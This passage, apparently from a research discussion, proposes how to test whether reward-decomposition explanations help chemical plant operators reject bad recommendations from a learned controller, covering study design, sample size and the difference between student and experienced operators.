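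Measuring only speed would have missed the possible loss of awareness. An operator who clears an alarm quickly without understanding its cause may be badly prepared for the next one. Explanations might help operators stay aware. Students who rated the suggestions as easier to understand also tended to have higher awareness on one of the scales, although this may be because students who already understood the plant found the suggestions clearer.

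Abbas and colleagues tested whether recommendations help, but did not test whether explaining them by objective helps. A test of reward decomposition could give everyone the same plant, alarms and recommendations, and vary only the explanation. One group would see only the recommended move. A second would also see a reward difference explanation (RDX) comparing that move with holding the present setting. A third would see the move with forecasts of energy use, off-spec product and time outside limits.

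A better test would need to include some wrong recommendations, for example from a controller that cools the reactor toward a target that no longer suits the feed. Abbas and colleagues treated the learned controller's values as the best possible and counted any departure from them as an error. That was reasonable for their purpose, but if all the advice is good, the display that gets people to follow it most often scores best. A helpful explanation should make operators reject more bad moves without rejecting more good ones. If they accepted more of both, the display would have increased only their trust.

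Such a test needs more people than you might expect from these studies. Suppose operators reject 60 percent of bad recommendations without an explanation and 80 percent with one. If each person faced a single bad recommendation, researchers would need about 80 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. Few plants have that many operators, so each operator could face several bad recommendations over a long session and use both displays in different scenarios. Bad recommendations should stay fairly uncommon, or people will start to distrust everything on the screen.

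Students could take part in early trials, but the final test needs working operators. When Abbas and colleagues compared individual participants, those who knew the industry better tended to rely on the written procedures, while those with the least experience preferred the AI's suggestions. Experienced operators may therefore pay less attention than students to a reward display, particularly when they also have to attend to alarms.
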